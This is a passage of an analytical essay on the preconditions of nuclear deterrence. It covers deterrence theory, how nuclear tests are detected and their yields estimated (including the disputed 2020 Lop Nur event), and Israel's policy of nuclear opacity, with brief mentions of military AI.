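# Observability, testing and attribution as preconditions of deterrence: nuclear weapons and AI

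## What a rival must know before a threat can deter

Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by making the would-be attacker fear the consequences. Rulers practised it long before 1945, but nuclear weapons made it central to strategy because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities within hours without first defeating its army. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, and scholars have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

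How well a deterrent threat works depends on how the adversary perceives it, a point that *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats as fundamental. A working missile does not deter an enemy who thinks it is a dummy, and a convincing dummy deters just as well as a real missile until the enemy discovers the mistake. It therefore matters what a rival has to believe and what could convince it.

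### Punishment and the second strike

A state can discourage an attack by building defences strong enough to make it fail, or by threatening to hurt the attacker so badly that even a successful attack would not be worth it. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist and the best-known optimist about nuclear proliferation, kept these strictly apart in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) and reserved the word "deterrence" for the threat to hurt. His example of pure defence was the Maginot Line, the chain of French fortifications against Germany, which could block an invader but not punish one. A purely deterrent force protects nobody once an attack is under way. Many later writers, Lonergan among them, call both methods deterrence and distinguish "denial" (defence) from "punishment" (the threat to hurt). Deterrence by punishment is the kind that matters here.

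The obvious response to such a threat is to destroy the weapons before their owner can fire them. Albert Wohlstetter's Cold War paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* therefore criticized measuring deterrence by counting each side's weapons. One outmoded atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. The paper argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", which means having a second-strike force of weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. A small force that can do this is a better deterrent than a large force that would be destroyed in the first attack.

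### The atom as equalizer

If survival counts for more than size, a small country might be able to deter a much larger one. The retired French general Pierre Gallois (1960) drew this conclusion in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire*, under the heading "there are no longer strong or weak". He imagined Denmark facing the Soviet Union without its allies. Denmark had never managed to make imperial Germany or the Third Reich respect its sovereignty, but Gallois argued that a single submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the North Sea would force an invader to risk half a dozen large cities for Jutland. He admitted that firing the missiles would be a kind of suicide for Denmark, and that a Danish government might well prefer servitude to annihilation, but he doubted that an invader would dare to bet on it.

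Gallois made the same argument for Britain, using real forces. He compared Britain's 150 bombers, 60 Thor missiles, four army divisions and 42 submarines with 1,300 Soviet strategic bombers, hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet bloc's 250 divisions and 450 submarines. Despite that superiority, Britain could still burn twenty or thirty Russian cities in reply to an attack on its own soil, so Gallois judged the two sides balanced. Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* credits him with the principle at the heart of French nuclear doctrine, the "equalizing power" of the atom, which means that a weaker state can deter a much stronger one because it can inflict damage the stronger state will not accept.

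Waltz reached a similar conclusion by considering how leaders misjudge wars. Before a conventional war, leaders can convince themselves that they have a narrow advantage, and even if they are wrong, their country will probably survive the defeat. But a leader who wonders whether a nuclear war would destroy two of their cities or ten is no longer thinking about running the risk, so the estimate can be wildly wrong without changing the decision. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a hostile review in The National Interest of a book he wrote with the political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz later went further and came to believe that nuclear weapons also make small conventional armies equivalent to large ones, since nobody can use a large army against a nuclear power.

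Gallois qualified his slogan. He conceded that a national deterrent is believable only in extreme peril, when a government must choose between near-total destruction and the harshest servitude, and that this choice becomes starker as the two sides become more unequal. A Danish submarine, for example, might protect Denmark's existence but would not protect its fishing rights.

The Danish case also depends on conditions that Gallois assumed and that Denmark cannot establish just by asserting them. Moscow has to know that the submarine exists, think that its missiles work, doubt that the Soviet navy could find it, and expect the Danes to know who attacked them.

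### Why rivals discount a bare claim of strength

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of the difficulty. Fearon asks why sensible governments fight when war is destructive and they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both sides $80. If they agreed on who was stronger, they could find a split that both preferred to war.

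States disagree about their relative strength partly because each has private information about its own weapons, plans and willingness to fight. Fearon showed why talk alone fails to resolve the disagreement. If a rival demanded less from any state that announced it was strong, every state would make the announcement, including weak ones, because it carries no penalty and brings a better deal. A rival who understands this learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever it hears. Germany could have asked Britain and Russia in 1914 what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but it would have had trouble knowing whether to believe the answer.

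A state may also hide its strength because revealing it would show the enemy where to strike or spoil a surprise attack of its own. Silence is therefore as poor a guide to a state's strength as boasting. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Deterrence can therefore fail when a state doubts its rival's strength, but that doubt is not enough to predict that it will.

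In Fearon's account, a state can persuade a rival by sending a signal that a weaker or less determined state would find too burdensome to send. He lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they proved false. These signals can be dangerous. Mobilizing an army, for example, may show that a government is serious partly because it creates a real chance of war. Evidence of a capability can be judged more directly, by whether a state without the weapon could have produced the same evidence. This standard is hard to meet with AI because, as Lonergan notes, its opacity and the incentives to keep it secret make it difficult to influence a rival by revealing a capability.

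### Four beliefs that "credibility" lumps together

The word "credible", applied to a deterrent, covers at least four separate beliefs held by the attacker, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

**The capability works.** Gallois and Waltz both thought a rival needs little proof of this. Gallois (1962), in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive*, imagined a great power that had never exploded a bomb but could show foreign experts its science and its finished charges. He argued that nobody could sensibly treat that country as unarmed, because the penalty for guessing wrong would be too large. Waltz pointed out that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was an untested design, and that Egypt could not know whether Israel, which had apparently held no test, had zero, ten or twenty warheads.

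**Enough of the arsenal would survive.** An attacker hoping to disarm a small nuclear state must know how many warheads it has, where they all are, and that the state won't move or fire them first. Waltz thought such certainty was almost impossible to obtain. A small power could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others infer that it had more than ten real ones. He recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz also insisted that a force should not have to fire early to survive. Such a force endangers its owner as well, because it may fire in response to a false alarm.

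**A rival must believe before attacking that the victim would identify it.** The victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. Waltz dismissed the fear that a state might set off a nuclear weapon anonymously, arguing that the attacker could never be sure of staying hidden. Sagan worried more about terrorists, whose bombs, he said, would have "no return address". If an attacker did not expect to be identified, even excellent detective work afterward comes too late to deter it.

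**The victim would retaliate.** Resolve differs in kind from the other three conditions. Tests, satellites and forensic laboratories can supply evidence about bombs, submarines and culprits, but they reveal very little about what a leader will order after an attack. Waltz argued that a state defending its own territory will usually have the stronger will, and that the attacker knows it. This makes a state's threat to defend itself more credible, but it helps much less when the threat is made on behalf of another state.

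A state can meet some of these conditions but not others. A fleet of proven bombers parked on one airfield works but would not survive an attack. A submarine may be impossible to find but carry missiles that the enemy thinks won't work.

### The condition in numbers

Gallois and Waltz both describe deterrence as a comparison, in which the punishment must outweigh whatever the attacker hopes to win. A simplified version in symbols shows how the beliefs combine:

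**w × u × a × D > G**

Here *w* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the capability works and that enough of it would survive, *u* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim would use it, *a* is the chance that the victim would correctly identify the attacker, *D* is the damage and *G* is the attacker's gain. The left-hand side is the punishment the attacker should expect on average. If the attacker sees an 80% chance that the weapon works and a 50% chance that enough survives, *w* is 40%.

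Suppose the gain is 10 units, measured on the same scale as the damage from retaliation. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, the product of the three probabilities need only exceed 1%. If retaliation would do only 20 units, the product must exceed 50%.

| Damage threatened | Product needed to outweigh a gain of 10 | Three equal probabilities that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 1% | about 22% each |
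| 100 | above 10% | about 47% each |
| 20 | above 50% | about 80% each |
| 10 or less | impossible | none |

With damage of 1,000, an attacker can think retaliation unlikely on all three counts and still have good reason not to attack. With damage of 20, the threat barely deters an attacker who holds each of the three beliefs at 80%, and it fails if any one of them drops to 75%.

So the greater the threatened damage, the less certainty deterrence needs. This is why Gallois could accept doubts about whether Denmark would fire. Suppose Moscow thought there was a one in twenty chance that Copenhagen would fire, was 90% sure that the submarine would survive with working missiles, and was certain to be identified as the invader. These multiply to a 4.5% chance of punishment. With damage of 1,000, the expected punishment is 45, well above a gain of 10. Waltz likewise argued that "a low probability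 of carrying a highly destructive attack home" is enough. A weapon that does modest damage can deter only if the rival has excellent evidence that the threat would be carried out.

Because the terms multiply, however, a threat cannot deter if any one of them is zero, no matter how much damage retaliation would do. An attacker who is certain of remaining anonymous, for example, has no reason to fear even the largest arsenal.

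### Where the arithmetic misleads

Simply multiplying the probabilities wrongly treats them as independent. A government that is unsure who attacked it will hesitate to retaliate, so doubt about attribution also lowers a rival's belief that the weapons will be used. One can fix this by asking how likely retaliation is *given* that the weapons survived and the victim has identified a culprit. The link between damage and resolve is harder to handle. Gallois himself conceded that a weak state could strike only at the enemy's population and would invite its own destruction by doing so. If a threat becomes ten times more terrible but less than a tenth as believable, it deters less than before.

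The inequality also depends on the attacker weighing costs. Waltz, drawing on work by Shai Feldman, replied that leaders need only be sensitive to costs, not calculate them intricately, and that supposedly irrational rulers such as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had backed off when the danger became real. Scott Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* uses a theory of organizations to dispute this, arguing that professional militaries have biases and routines that can lead to war even when the costs of war outweigh the gains. The National Interest objects that many wars have no clear attacker. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each hoped the other would back down over Poland. In 1962 American leaders accepted a showdown over Cuba even though they were afraid and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had recognized that it could lead to general war. These cases do not refute the inequality, but they show that the "gain" from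 attacking can include avoiding a humiliating retreat, which a rival may badly underestimate.

Finally, the inequality leaves out the harm of punishing the wrong party. Waltz suggested that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to behave carefully, because a state hit by an anonymous attack might claim to have traced it to Libya and seize the chance to strike. But the risk of being wrongly blamed can just as easily weaken deterrence, because a threat deters a state only if holding back keeps it safe, a requirement that Lonergan traces to the strategist Thomas Schelling. Suppose attacking carries a 2.5% chance of retaliation that does 1,000 units of damage. The expected loss is 25, which outweighs a gain of 10. But if a peaceful state already faces a 2% chance of suffering the same blow by mistake, it expects to lose 20 by doing nothing. Attacking then adds only 5 to its expected loss, so it is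 better off attacking for a gain of 10.

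## How nuclear tests prove a capability and how others detect them

A demonstration is an event that gives others evidence that a capability works. A nuclear test is the standard example because it produces evidence that a state without a bomb could not. Such a state could imitate the tremor of a small nuclear explosion by detonating a few thousand tonnes of chemical explosive underground, but it could not imitate the fresh radioactive material that a nuclear explosion creates. Gallois and Waltz thought that a state could convince rivals that it had a bomb without testing one, but most nuclear states have tested.

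### What a test shows and what it leaves open

A successful test shows that the design explodes and roughly how much energy it releases. Scientists express this energy, or yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, in tonnes, kilotons (thousands of tonnes) or megatons (millions of tonnes). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

The bomb's designers need this information too. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, recall that the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test, expected 6 megatons and got 15. In 1957 American scientists ran a safety test called Coulomb-C. Most such tests checked that a warhead would not go off if one of its conventional charges exploded by accident. Coulomb-C produced an unexpected 500 tons and forced the evacuation of much of the surrounding area.

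A test shows much less about whether the state could use the bomb in a war. A device assembled in a tunnel can be too heavy for any missile to lift. A missile warhead has to be small and light, and it has to work after the shaking of launch and the heat of reentry. Test flights with dummy warheads provide some of the missing evidence. China went further in 1966, when it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory.

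A test also doesn't show how many bombs a state has, since the state may have used its only one. Detecting a test makes a rival more confident that the weapon works, but not that enough weapons would survive an attack.

### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. According to Burr (2009), the Soviets kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme.

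American intelligence did not expect a test so soon. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, though it thought mid-1950 possible. It repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. Tight Soviet security explains part of the mistake, but the CIA's analysts also ignored evidence from its own agents, who had learned a good deal about eastern Germany's production of distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal.

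The Air Force found out because a few officials had worried earlier about how to detect distant atomic tests. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had any way of doing so. It had none, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked on the problem at the Naval Research Laboratory. That September General Eisenhower gave the air force responsibility for detection, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was running. Weather aircraft flew regular routes over the northern Pacific with filter papers to catch radioactive dust from an explosion in the open air.

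On 3 September one of these aircraft, a WB-29, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska, where technicians checked its filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. This was the system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111.

More flights then collected more samples. The Americans warned Britain that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft also found traces. The Navy had a cheaper method, which was to collect rainwater. Friedman's group had noticed that radiation on their laboratory roof rose when it rained, because rain washes radioactive particles out of the air. They put up large aluminium roofs in Washington and at Kodiak in Alaska, ran the rainwater into tanks, and added aluminium sulphate to make the particles sink, as waterworks do to remove mud. Samples from Kodiak gave tens of thousands of counts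 per minute, while a filter paper from the Air Force gave only a few.

Chemists used the samples to date the explosion. A bomb instantly splits uranium or plutonium atoms into a mixture of radioactive isotopes, each of which then decays at its own fixed rate. The short-lived isotopes become scarcer relative to the long-lived ones, so chemists can use the ratio between two isotopes to calculate when the explosion happened. Suppose a bomb makes equal amounts of two isotopes, one that loses half its atoms every eight days and one that barely decays. If a sample contains a quarter as much of the first as of the second, the explosion happened 16 days earlier. The same ratios help rule out a reactor, which produces isotopes over months and so leaves a mixture of ages.

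The Naval Research Laboratory concluded that the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. The Air Force's detection office put it between 27 and 30 August. The US Weather Bureau traced the wind back from where aircraft had collected the dust and estimated 27 to 29 August. Chemists also identified plutonium, so the Americans knew what kind of bomb it was. Much later, analysts found weak sound signals in the records of two stations and used them to determine the explosion's place, time and size more precisely.

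President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949). He said only that the government had evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", and gave neither a date nor an explanation of how the government knew. In its reply, the Soviet government did not admit to the test and tried to give the impression that the country had had the bomb since 1947.

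Moscow had therefore convinced Washington without sending a signal in Fearon's sense, an action that a state takes partly in order to be believed. The Soviet Union would have preferred the Americans not to notice. If anything, this made the evidence more convincing, because nobody could suspect the Soviets of staging the explosion for an American audience. The news also had the effect the Soviets had hoped to avoid, since it helped to prompt NSC 68, a US government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South.

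The Americans still knew very little about how many weapons the Soviet Union had. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic weapons on the north-western United States and fly home. But the Soviet Union had a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin to produce them in quantity until 1953. This overestimate of Soviet capability helped Moscow's deterrence.

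### Four kinds of sensor

Catching dust works well for detecting explosions in the open air, but the rock around an underground explosion can trap nearly all of the radioactive material. Most testing moved underground after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing elsewhere. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere. It has 188 signatories, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. The nine include the United States and China.

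The CTBTO in Vienna, which prepares for the treaty, already runs the treaty's monitoring network, which uses four kinds of sensor. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO (2026).

Seismic stations, which record vibrations travelling through the Earth, are the main means of detecting underground tests. Analysts can calculate where the vibrations began by comparing when they reach several stations. Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in or near the sea. A few are enough because underwater sound can cross a whole ocean without losing much strength. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the air by recording sound too low for people to hear, which can travel thousands of kilometres.

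Radionuclide stations on the ground filter radioactive particles from the air, as the WB-29 did in flight in 1949. Some also check for radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out of an underground test site. Radionuclides can show that an explosion was nuclear, whereas the other sensors can at best show that something exploded, because a large enough chemical explosion could produce similar waves. But the wind has to carry the material to a station, and a well-sealed tunnel may leak too little to detect. Governments also have their own sensors, including satellites such as the American Vela that recorded a disputed flash in 1979.

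Seismic stations record many earthquakes, so analysts need to distinguish explosions from them. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate the depth of the source, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can dig.

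These comparisons work best on strong signals that many stations have recorded. In a weak event, the shear waves may be lost in background noise, and perhaps only one station is close enough to record anything useful. Analysts do better at sites where a state has tested before, because they can compare a new signal with recordings of known explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two experts at a US weapons laboratory who wrote that such comparisons may reveal underground explosions of only a few tons.

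### North Korea's six tests

The CTBTO's network detected all six of the tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The explosions were large enough for seismologists to estimate their yields from their magnitudes. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each whole step means that the ground moves ten times as far. A formula that seismologists commonly use for explosions in hard rock is:

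**magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)**

Rearranging it gives the yield:

**yield in kilotons = 10^((magnitude − 4.45) / 0.75)**

The table applies the formula to the magnitudes that the US Geological Survey assigned to the six tests.

| Date | Magnitude | Yield from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 kilotons |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 kilotons |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
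| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 kilotons |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 kilotons |

These yields are rough estimates, because how much a bomb shakes the ground depends on the surrounding rock and the depth of the explosion. For the 2017 test, South Korea's defence ministry estimated about 50 kilotons, while the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR eventually settled on about 250. Even so, North Korea clearly went in eleven years from an explosion far smaller than Hiroshima's to one several times larger than Hiroshima's.

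Unlike Stalin, North Korea's leaders announced their tests and wanted to impress people, but they could not control what the seismometers recorded. In January 2016 they claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb, but many outside experts doubted it because the explosion was so small. When they made the same claim in 2017, the larger explosion made it much easier to believe. Neither test could show whether a North Korean warhead would survive re-entry on its way to an American city.

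Jung (2026), in *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, reports on a study of 17 years of seismic data. Kim Kwang-hee of Pusan National University and his colleagues concluded that North Korea's nuclear tests had damaged the rock and triggered more than 1,000 earthquakes, the strongest of magnitude 3.4. Anyone monitoring a test site therefore cannot assume that a tremor there is another test.

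### The tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, also told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's acknowledged testing ended in 1996, after 45 explosions. Liang notes that Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

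On 17 February, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The United States has not tested since 1992, but President Trump said in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

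The CTBTO first said that its network had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Both events were far below that level, so the organization could not say with confidence what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor without being able to identify it. By the formula above, a 500-tonne explosion in firm contact with rock would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and would move the ground about 30 times as far as an event of magnitude 2.75.

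The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, but analysts cannot locate such weak signals precisely. NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region but said it could not determine the source.

NORSAR's analysis gives the American claim some support. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when analysts have good data from only one station. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny that China had carried out a test.

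Satellite photographs were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But China could have used another part of the site, or worked in the same tunnels without leaving anything visible from above. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, took the accusation seriously because the site had been so active and the US government might have secret intelligence. Yeaw would not say whether it did. The public evidence is consistent with a small explosion but too weak to establish that one took place, let alone a nuclear one.

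### How large could the explosion have been?

The American officials said that China had used decoupling to hide the test's true size. Decoupling means exploding a nuclear device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of the shock passes into the ground. In a large cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and shakes them less. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome, in a test called Sterling.

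Decoupling makes a huge difference to the estimate. If the 2020 event was an explosion in firm contact with rock, the formula gives:

**10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 0.005 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes**

If a cavity had reduced the ground motion by a factor of 70, the magnitude without the cavity would have been higher by log₁₀(70), or about 1.85, for a total of 4.6. The formula then gives a yield of about 1.6 kilotons, roughly 300 times as much.

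The factor of 70, the best result on record, came from salt. According to Liang, a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences put the figure for other rock at 20 to 40. Liang adds that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, but Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as a salt lake and therefore well suited to decoupling. Liang also treats the factor as a reduction in apparent yield rather than ground movement, which leads to smaller numbers.

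| Decoupling factor | Yield if the factor reduces ground movement | Yield if the factor reduces apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 20 | 290 tonnes | 110 tonnes |
| 40 | 740 tonnes | 220 tonnes |
| 70 | 1,600 tonnes | 380 tonnes |

Even the 5-tonne figure is uncertain. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of 2.5. Seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions, and it may not hold for very small ones. If magnitude rose by 1 for each tenfold increase in yield, instead of by 0.75, the estimate would be 20 tonnes. Dando estimated "perhaps tens of tons" without decoupling and hundreds of tons, or even a kiloton, with it. The 1.6-kiloton figure has the same uncertainties and also assumes a nearly ideal cavity, so it is better read as a rough upper end than as a best guess.

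The yield matters because it limits what China could have learned. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton also let a state work on better designs and check that a compact weapon works. If the faint tremor was a test at all, it could therefore have been either a safety experiment or a step toward a new warhead.

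A secret test may help a weapon's designers, but it does little to deter rivals who do not know it happened. China also had no need to prove that it could build a bomb. Secrecy would undermine deterrence for a country that had never tested, because other governments would have little reason to believe it had a bomb if its first explosion were faint enough to pass for an earthquake. Small hidden tests are a greater problem for arms control, which depends on each side knowing that the other is not secretly improving its weapons.

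### Looking below 500 tonnes

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the monitoring network was originally meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes anywhere in the world and can now detect 500 (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). He expected further improvement, but said the network would never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

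For those, the treaty relies on other methods, including sending inspectors to the site. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia when Floyd gave the interview. Inspectors cannot carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force. Sources also disagree somewhat about what they would be looking for. Liang says the treaty's negotiators shared an understanding that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty has no agreed definition of a test, and that the line is hard to draw in practice.

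The United States has meanwhile been studying decoupling directly. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. According to NNSA (2026), the purpose was to improve detection of the kind of test that the US government says China carried out. The researchers recorded ground movement, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They also used radioactive tracers, and took samples to look for these and for chemicals from the explosion. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that Matthew Napoli, an official at the agency, later described preparing a very large cavity 1,000 feet underground for the work.

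An experiment like this is useful because the researchers know exactly what they exploded, so they can measure how much the cavity muffles the shock and whether any other signals escape. The results might help analysts reinterpret the 2020 recordings, but they cannot supply measurements that nobody took at the time. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may already explain why Washington's language about China became much firmer.

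Visits could provide another kind of evidence. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. China had raised the idea first, according to CNN's source, and the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. A laboratory visit would not settle what happened in a tunnel at Lop Nur, but Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the test sites themselves. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

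In an interview Kommersant published three days earlier, Floyd had still described the worldwide moratorium on testing as in place. He warned that if one major nuclear power broke it, others would very probably follow.

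## Nuclear deterrence without an acknowledged test

Israel has never acknowledged testing a nuclear weapon, or even having one, yet almost every government treats it as a nuclear power. South Africa built six bombs without exploding any of them. For about a decade before Pakistan's first test, India believed that Pakistan could make a bomb. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan each had to rely on something other than an announced explosion to convince their rivals.

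### Israel's opacity

Opacity is a policy of neither confirming nor testing a capability that others believe exists. The historian Avner Cohen uses the word for Israel's policy, which Israelis call *amimut*. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen's Interview*, his *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) is still the definitive history of the programme. Israel officially says it will not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told a Pentagon official that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised did not count as introduced, so avoiding a test was part of the policy from the start.

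American officials had little doubt that Israel was developing nuclear weapons. *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (Cohen, 2020) describes a newly released record from January 1965 in which Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats he was nearly certain that Israel had begun a weapons project. By July 1969 Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser, and a memorandum to Nixon that month predicted that by the end of 1970 Israel would have 24 to 30 French missiles, ten of them with nuclear warheads (The Washington Times, 2009).

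Some of Nixon's senior officials wanted to confront Israel. Nixon decided instead that Washington could live with an undeclared Israeli bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). He and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in September 1969, which no single document records. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, write that the United States accepted Israel's nuclear status in return for Israel keeping it ambiguous and low-key. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the White House then ended the yearly American visits to the Dimona reactor. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that Israel certainly had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did, according to documents reported by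 History News Network.

Secrecy also kept parts of the American government ignorant. Intelligence analysts judged in 1974 that Israel had already stockpiled a small number of weapons, but the State Department reported in 1978 that there was no basis for concluding whether it had any. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and a detailed description of the plant, and experts who advised the newspaper thought Israel might have enough material for 100 to 200 bombs. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Burr and Cohen write that his disclosures apparently gave American intelligence experts new information too.

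### What the bomb did for Israel in 1973 and 1991

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. If Israel's bomb was meant to prevent any major war with its neighbours, it failed. Defenders of opacity reply that neither attacker tried to conquer Israel itself. Egypt planned to seize a strip of land east of the Suez Canal and then negotiate. Gallois had already conceded that a nuclear threat protects a country's existence far better than its lesser interests, and occupied territory falls between the two.

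Egypt also had a non-nuclear reason to stop where it did. Its troops depended on anti-aircraft missiles near the canal, and it lost more than 200 vehicles when its tanks advanced beyond that cover on 14 October. Egypt would probably have fought much the same war if Israel had not had nuclear weapons, so its restraint is weak evidence for the theory that those weapons deterred a larger attack, though consistent with it.

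Israel's leaders may have considered giving up their nuclear ambiguity during the war. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Meir's ministers, told Cohen decades later that on the second day of fighting Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. Azaryahu said Meir refused.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel. It had chemical weapons, but every warhead that reached Israel was conventional. Israel's nuclear arsenal did not prevent missile attacks on its cities, but it may have deterred chemical attacks. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to hold back, though. The United States had threatened severe retaliation for chemical attacks, and Iraq's chemical warheads may not have worked well. He also wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war, hoping this would drive Arab states out of the American coalition, so he may have welcomed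 some retaliation.

Neither case shows that an announced test would have helped Israel more than opacity did. Britain had been testing nuclear weapons for thirty years when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina had no reason to think British bombs would fail, but it could still doubt that Britain would use them over the islands.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

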